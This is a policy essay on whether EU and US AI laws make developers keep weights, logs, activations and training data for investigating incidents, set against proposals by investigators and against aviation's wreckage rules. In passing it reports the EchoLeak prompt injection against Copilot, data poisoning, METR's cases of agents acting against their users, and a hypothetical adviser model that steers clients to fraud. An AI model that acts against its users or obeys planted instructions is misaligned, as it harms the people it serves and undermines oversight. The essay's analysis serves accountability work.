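A notice like the one that 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI arrives after an incident, when some of the evidence may already be gone. Several AI laws require companies to keep records from the start, but most of these are documents about a system. The European Union, California and New York all regulate developers of powerful models, but none expressly requires them to keep the weights of a model that has caused harm.

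The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. It also regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

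In the US, California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that the first two laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties in those two laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Artifact | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models (Act and code) | California and New York |
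|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No duty to keep them | No duty to keep them, but the Commission can demand access to a model | No duty to keep them, but developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights |
| Configuration | Description of the system and its changes, 10 years | Description of the model, 10 years | Public report when a developer releases a model |
| Prompts, outputs and other logs | Logs of events, at least 6 months | Documentation of serious incidents, at least 5 years | No duty to keep them |
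| Activations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Description, 10 years; regulators can demand access to the data | Description, 10 years, and a public summary | No duty to keep it |

The record-keeping rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Garrigues reports that systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The postponement covers Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26, which contain the main duties to keep logs and documents.

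### Weights and configuration

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation describes the system's design, its versions and the changes made over its life, and includes signed test reports. An investigator could learn from it when the provider changed the model, but couldn't run the old or new version, because the documentation doesn't include the model itself.

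Article 18 requires each EU country to decide how the documentation will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt. Anthropic's promise to keep its weights doesn't cover bankruptcy, but lawmakers could apply a similar requirement to weights.

Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, in order to evaluate it. The Commission can't evaluate a version that the developer has already deleted. The code of practice gives developers a reason to delete retired models they don't want to pay to guard, because its security measures apply only until the developer publishes the weights or securely erases them.

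California and New York require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Gluck, the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, among other subjects. The legislators were evidently thinking about theft, and the risk of theft is also a serious objection to any duty to archive. Encrypting the archive and splitting the key among several holders would meet much of that objection. Cost is a weak objection to archiving weights, because archive storage is cheap.

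The laws require even less information about configuration. California and New York require developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, giving the model's release date, intended uses, restrictions and a summary of the risk assessments. In Illinois, the duty extends to substantially modified models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An overnight edit to a system prompt, like the one that changed Grok's answers, probably isn't a substantial modification. Even if it were, the report would not normally include the prompt.

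### Prompts, outputs and other logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

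For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the context window or the output. A provider could therefore argue that a list of times, model names and error codes is enough, although nobody could replay an incident from it. Technical standards could prevent this by specifying what a language model's log must contain.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep only the logs under its control, and data protection law can require a shorter period. Six months is much longer than the 30 days common for API requests. It would have preserved a client's conversation with the adviser, which was four months old when she complained. It might not have been enough for an incident like Anthropic's fourth, which the company found six to eight months after it happened.

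But the adviser probably isn't a high-risk system, because Annex III lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. Older financial law would help the client more. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to keep records of their services and transactions, including electronic communications about client orders, for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. Legislators wrote those rules with brokers' telephone calls in mind, so the rules don't clearly cover a retrieved passage or a hidden system message.

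A second problem arises when a firm builds a high-risk system on another company's model, because the Act would generally treat the firm as the system's provider and the model company as its supplier. Article 19 might then require the firm to keep logs but not the model company, which knows what weights and serving software it ran. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs. An investigator's access to the supplier's records may therefore depend on how well the firm negotiated.

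### Activations and training data

These laws don't cover activations, which would be reasonable if developers had to keep the weights and tokens, because they could then recompute the activations. Without that requirement, an investigator may have no way to get the activations. Saved monitor scores are a better candidate for regulation. A score could plausibly count as an event under Article 12, but this is unclear from the Act.

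The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document in detail where their training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. Developers of general-purpose models have similar duties and must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

Article 74 goes further for high-risk systems, giving market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that enforce the Act) full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need it for their work. But it doesn't require providers to keep those datasets. If a provider has deleted the fine-tuning data, the regulator has only the description, which is unlikely to show that someone poisoned 30 examples.

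A law that expressly required developers to keep a sealed copy of their training data could also change what they destroy under copyright settlements. Anthropic's settlement with authors, for example, requires it to destroy pirated books unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Copyright owners would have good reason to object to such a law, so it would need to restrict use of the copy to investigations.

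No law in the table expressly requires developers to keep the records that could show whether training rewarded a behaviour, such as intermediate checkpoints and scored reinforcement learning attempts.

### What developers must do after an incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and then to investigate them. Article 73(6) is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to preserve evidence. It says that a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

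The wording has two weaknesses. The provider has to give notice, but it doesn't have to wait for permission or make a copy first. The rule also concerns alterations made while investigating, so a provider could argue that it doesn't apply to an emergency fix or a scheduled update.

Article 73 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

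Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the July attack to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The code of practice calls for more detail than the Act. A signatory should report the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and should keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the code's third draft called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable", and that the EU had not explained what information a root cause analysis should use. The final code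 likewise calls for information to the best of the signatory's knowledge, so a developer that deleted the relevant prompts after 30 days could honestly report that it doesn't know the cause.

### Testing LaRoche's argument about the state laws

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

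According to Gluck's summary of California's law, the incident reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York's requirements are the same. A developer could fill in all four items without giving the model's version or confirming that it still has the weights.

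California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois requires reports to its emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. A quick report could give a state time to demand that the developer stop deleting records. But the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, and by then logs kept for only 30 days may already be gone.

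California and New York require a developer that redacts a published framework or transparency report to keep the unredacted information for five years. That information could help establish what the developer knew about a risk before an incident, but it wouldn't include a record of what the model did. LegiScan reports that Illinois has retention rules for the results of the annual independent audits it requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit duties a year later.

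The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a forensic requirement. It would have made large developers record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The governor's amendments then made the Act more like California's, and Gluck's comparison of the amended text lists no such duty.

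LaRoche's argument therefore holds up well, though the state laws could still require preservation indirectly. Large developers must say in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. A promise in the framework to archive the weights after an incident would be enforceable, but the risk of a fine gives developers a reason not to make one.

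Gluck notes that the RAISE Act lets regulators make rules to implement it, so New York might be able to add a preservation duty without passing another law. Lawyers would need to determine whether the Act gives regulators enough authority to do that.

Developers must also follow general rules that apply to every company. In US federal cases, a party has to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it is in a lawsuit or should expect one. If it loses them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to repair the harm, but the harshest penalties require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The duty to preserve covers records after the adviser's client has threatened to sue, but it doesn't usually prohibit routine deletion in the months before she discovers the fraud.

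That gives developers an incentive to keep few records. Records that could explain an incident could also help the client win her case, and a court would struggle to punish a developer for a short deletion schedule adopted before anyone complained. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to keep more. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so it may not help with records deleted earlier. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like those of the adviser's clients.

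State lawmakers now seem more interested in outside audits than in retention. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent, state-licensed audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models. Audits could help with preservation if auditors picked an old output and asked the developer to reconstruct it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information on serious incidents.

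### The Justice Department's test of a reliable account

US companies have had another reason to keep records since December 3, 2026, when Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo. The Department of Justice (2026) describes it as guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson says the memo relies on a definition of AI broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The guidance would therefore apply to the adviser's firm as well as the model's provider.

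Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI did. The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The adviser's firm would have a good answer if it had chosen zero data retention to protect its clients' privacy and kept full logs in its own account, but not if it had let software move clients' money and kept no record anywhere. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies make because of privacy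 laws.

*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular recordkeeping procedure. Companies remain free to choose their own methods, as they are under the voluntary practices for training incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The memo would not require the adviser's firm to keep a context window for six months or its provider to keep a checkpoint.

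The memo has influence because prosecutors have discretion over charges and may give a company credit for a sensible compliance programme even if the programme failed to prevent misconduct. According to Smalley, under the memo, detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can also strongly support a finding that the programme worked. A company needs records to show any of this, so the memo partly offsets the incentive to delete them. The effect is limited to cases that might interest a federal prosecutor, and many incidents will never reach one because unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not a crime by itself.

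### What investigators have asked for

Ezell and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what developers and deployers should retain. They divide it into three categories:

- Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every model and of the surrounding software, including prompts, web pages, reasoning, filter results and actions. Timestamps and anonymised identifiers should connect them.
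- System documentation and access include a change log for each new version, covering the data and training methods used to update it. Investigators may also need access to the model and software that were running during the incident.
- Tool information includes what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction.

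The last category would help with the unauthorised transaction. The adviser's log might show a valid payment request, while only the bank's system shows that the account was already frozen or that an earlier request had timed out.

Ezell and colleagues apply their list to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot. The public advisories describe what happened but not how the hidden instructions got past Copilot's defences. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning. They would also need the change log for the defences, including Microsoft's later patch, to judge whether the patch fixed the cause.

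The proposal includes measures to limit cost and loss of privacy. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needed investigation. They would keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases, both of which apply to the adviser. Ordinary incident reports could contain redacted logs, and only investigators would see the full ones.

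Ezell and colleagues also suggest restricting who can get zero data retention, mainly because this could reduce misuse. Customers with strong privacy needs would probably resist, and some could meet the same goal by holding the logs themselves.

To protect trade secrets and security, the proposal would give investigators controlled access. They could work at the developer's offices or use a special interface that exposes more of the model than the public one does. Neither arrangement requires the weights to leave the company.

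Ezell and colleagues propose access to the same model version but don't say how long a developer should keep retired versions, although access is impossible once the weights are gone. They acknowledge that uncertainty about the law can discourage companies from documenting incidents, but they offer no solution to this fear of liability. They also acknowledge that without regulation, their recommendations depend on voluntary adoption.

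METR's proposal starts from the questions an investigation should answer. It grew out of experience with many incidents. In May 2026 the organisation documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
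- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- run classifiers over training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For an even deeper investigation, METR would also like ablations.

This list covers what investigators should be able to do. It doesn't set retention periods, but it implies that the developer has kept a runnable copy of the model, the environments and the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower initial ones that could establish basic facts sooner. In the OpenAI case, the outside investigators got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

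METR's list covers more about training than Ezell and colleagues' list does. It would let investigators search the data for the source of a behaviour, whereas from a change log they would learn only that the data had changed. Developers are likely to object more strongly to METR's list, because training data can contain trade secrets, personal information and copyrighted text. Running a classifier on the company's own machines and releasing only the counts would answer part of that objection, but an investigator would still have to look at some examples to know whether the classifier was working.

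In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They considered this essential for discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore for holding people responsible. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft standard that also covers motor commands and control decisions.

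A language model agent's context window and tool calls are the closest equivalents to sensor data and motor commands. The internal state is harder to match. Recording every activation would take far too much storage, but recording monitor scores and any written reasoning would be practical. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder would run all the time, so it would keep records that a later legal hold would miss.

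A recorder can't replace the model, though. After a robot injures someone, investigators can usually examine the robot as well as the recording. If the adviser's provider deletes the weights, a perfect recording of the conversation would show what the model did, but nobody could rerun the model with a different input.

### The rule for aircraft wreckage

US aviation law already imposes a preservation duty that starts automatically. An aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including flight, maintenance and voice recordings, after any accident or incident it has to report (49 CFR 830.10). The duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates crashes, takes custody of the material or releases it.

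Until the NTSB takes custody of aircraft wreckage, the operator can move it only to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. If the operator moves anything, it should make sketches, notes and photographs of the original position where possible. It must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise.

| Aviation rule | Possible AI equivalent | How well the comparison holds |
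|---|---|---|
| Preserve the wreckage | Keep the weights, serving software and configuration | Well, and a copy is enough |
| Move wreckage only when necessary, and document it first | Record the configuration before an emergency fix | Well |
| Preserve flight and voice recordings | Keep prompts, outputs and tool calls | Only if the system was already recording them |
| Preserve maintenance records | Keep update logs, and the data used for each update | Partly, since another company often holds them |
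| Keep everything until the NTSB releases it | Keep everything until a regulator releases it | Well in principle, but AI has no equivalent agency |

Model weights are easier to preserve than a wrecked aircraft, because a provider can archive the faulty version of the adviser's model and serve a safer one the same afternoon. Aviation's exception for protecting the public would also work well here, because it would let a firm cut off the adviser's access to clients' money at once.

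The duty's open-ended length is also useful, because a fixed period of six months or five years can end during an investigation or long after interest in the incident has faded. A rule that required developers to preserve the evidence until an authority released it would avoid both problems. The regulator would then need to review each hold regularly to protect privacy, because the records might include thousands of unrelated conversations. The court order over ChatGPT logs shows how broad a hold can become.

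The comparison is weaker for detection, because people notice a plane crash, while the adviser might steer clients towards a fraudulent product for months without anyone noticing. A provider following its normal schedule could have deleted the prompts before the duty to keep them began.

A preservation rule for AI would depend on a separate rule about what systems must record and for how long. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off. The plane landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours and recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Congress later required recorders that hold 25 hours.

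The aviation regulation also places the duty to preserve evidence on the operator. In the adviser's case, the operator is the financial firm, but the provider holds the model weights, which are the equivalent of the wreckage. A rule copied directly from aviation would require the firm to preserve weights it has never had. An AI version would need to bind both companies, and the firm's report would also need to trigger the provider's duty.

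Aviation law addresses the fear that records will end up in court better than the AI proposals do. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages and restricts the public release of cockpit voice recordings. Claimants can still use much of the factual evidence to hold an airline liable, but they can't show a jury the official findings that the airline's cooperation helped produce.

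A similar rule for AI could protect an independent agency's conclusions while leaving the logs and weights available to courts. Companies would have less to lose by helping investigators, but they would still have an incentive to keep few records, so legislators would have to set a minimum and penalise companies that fell below it.
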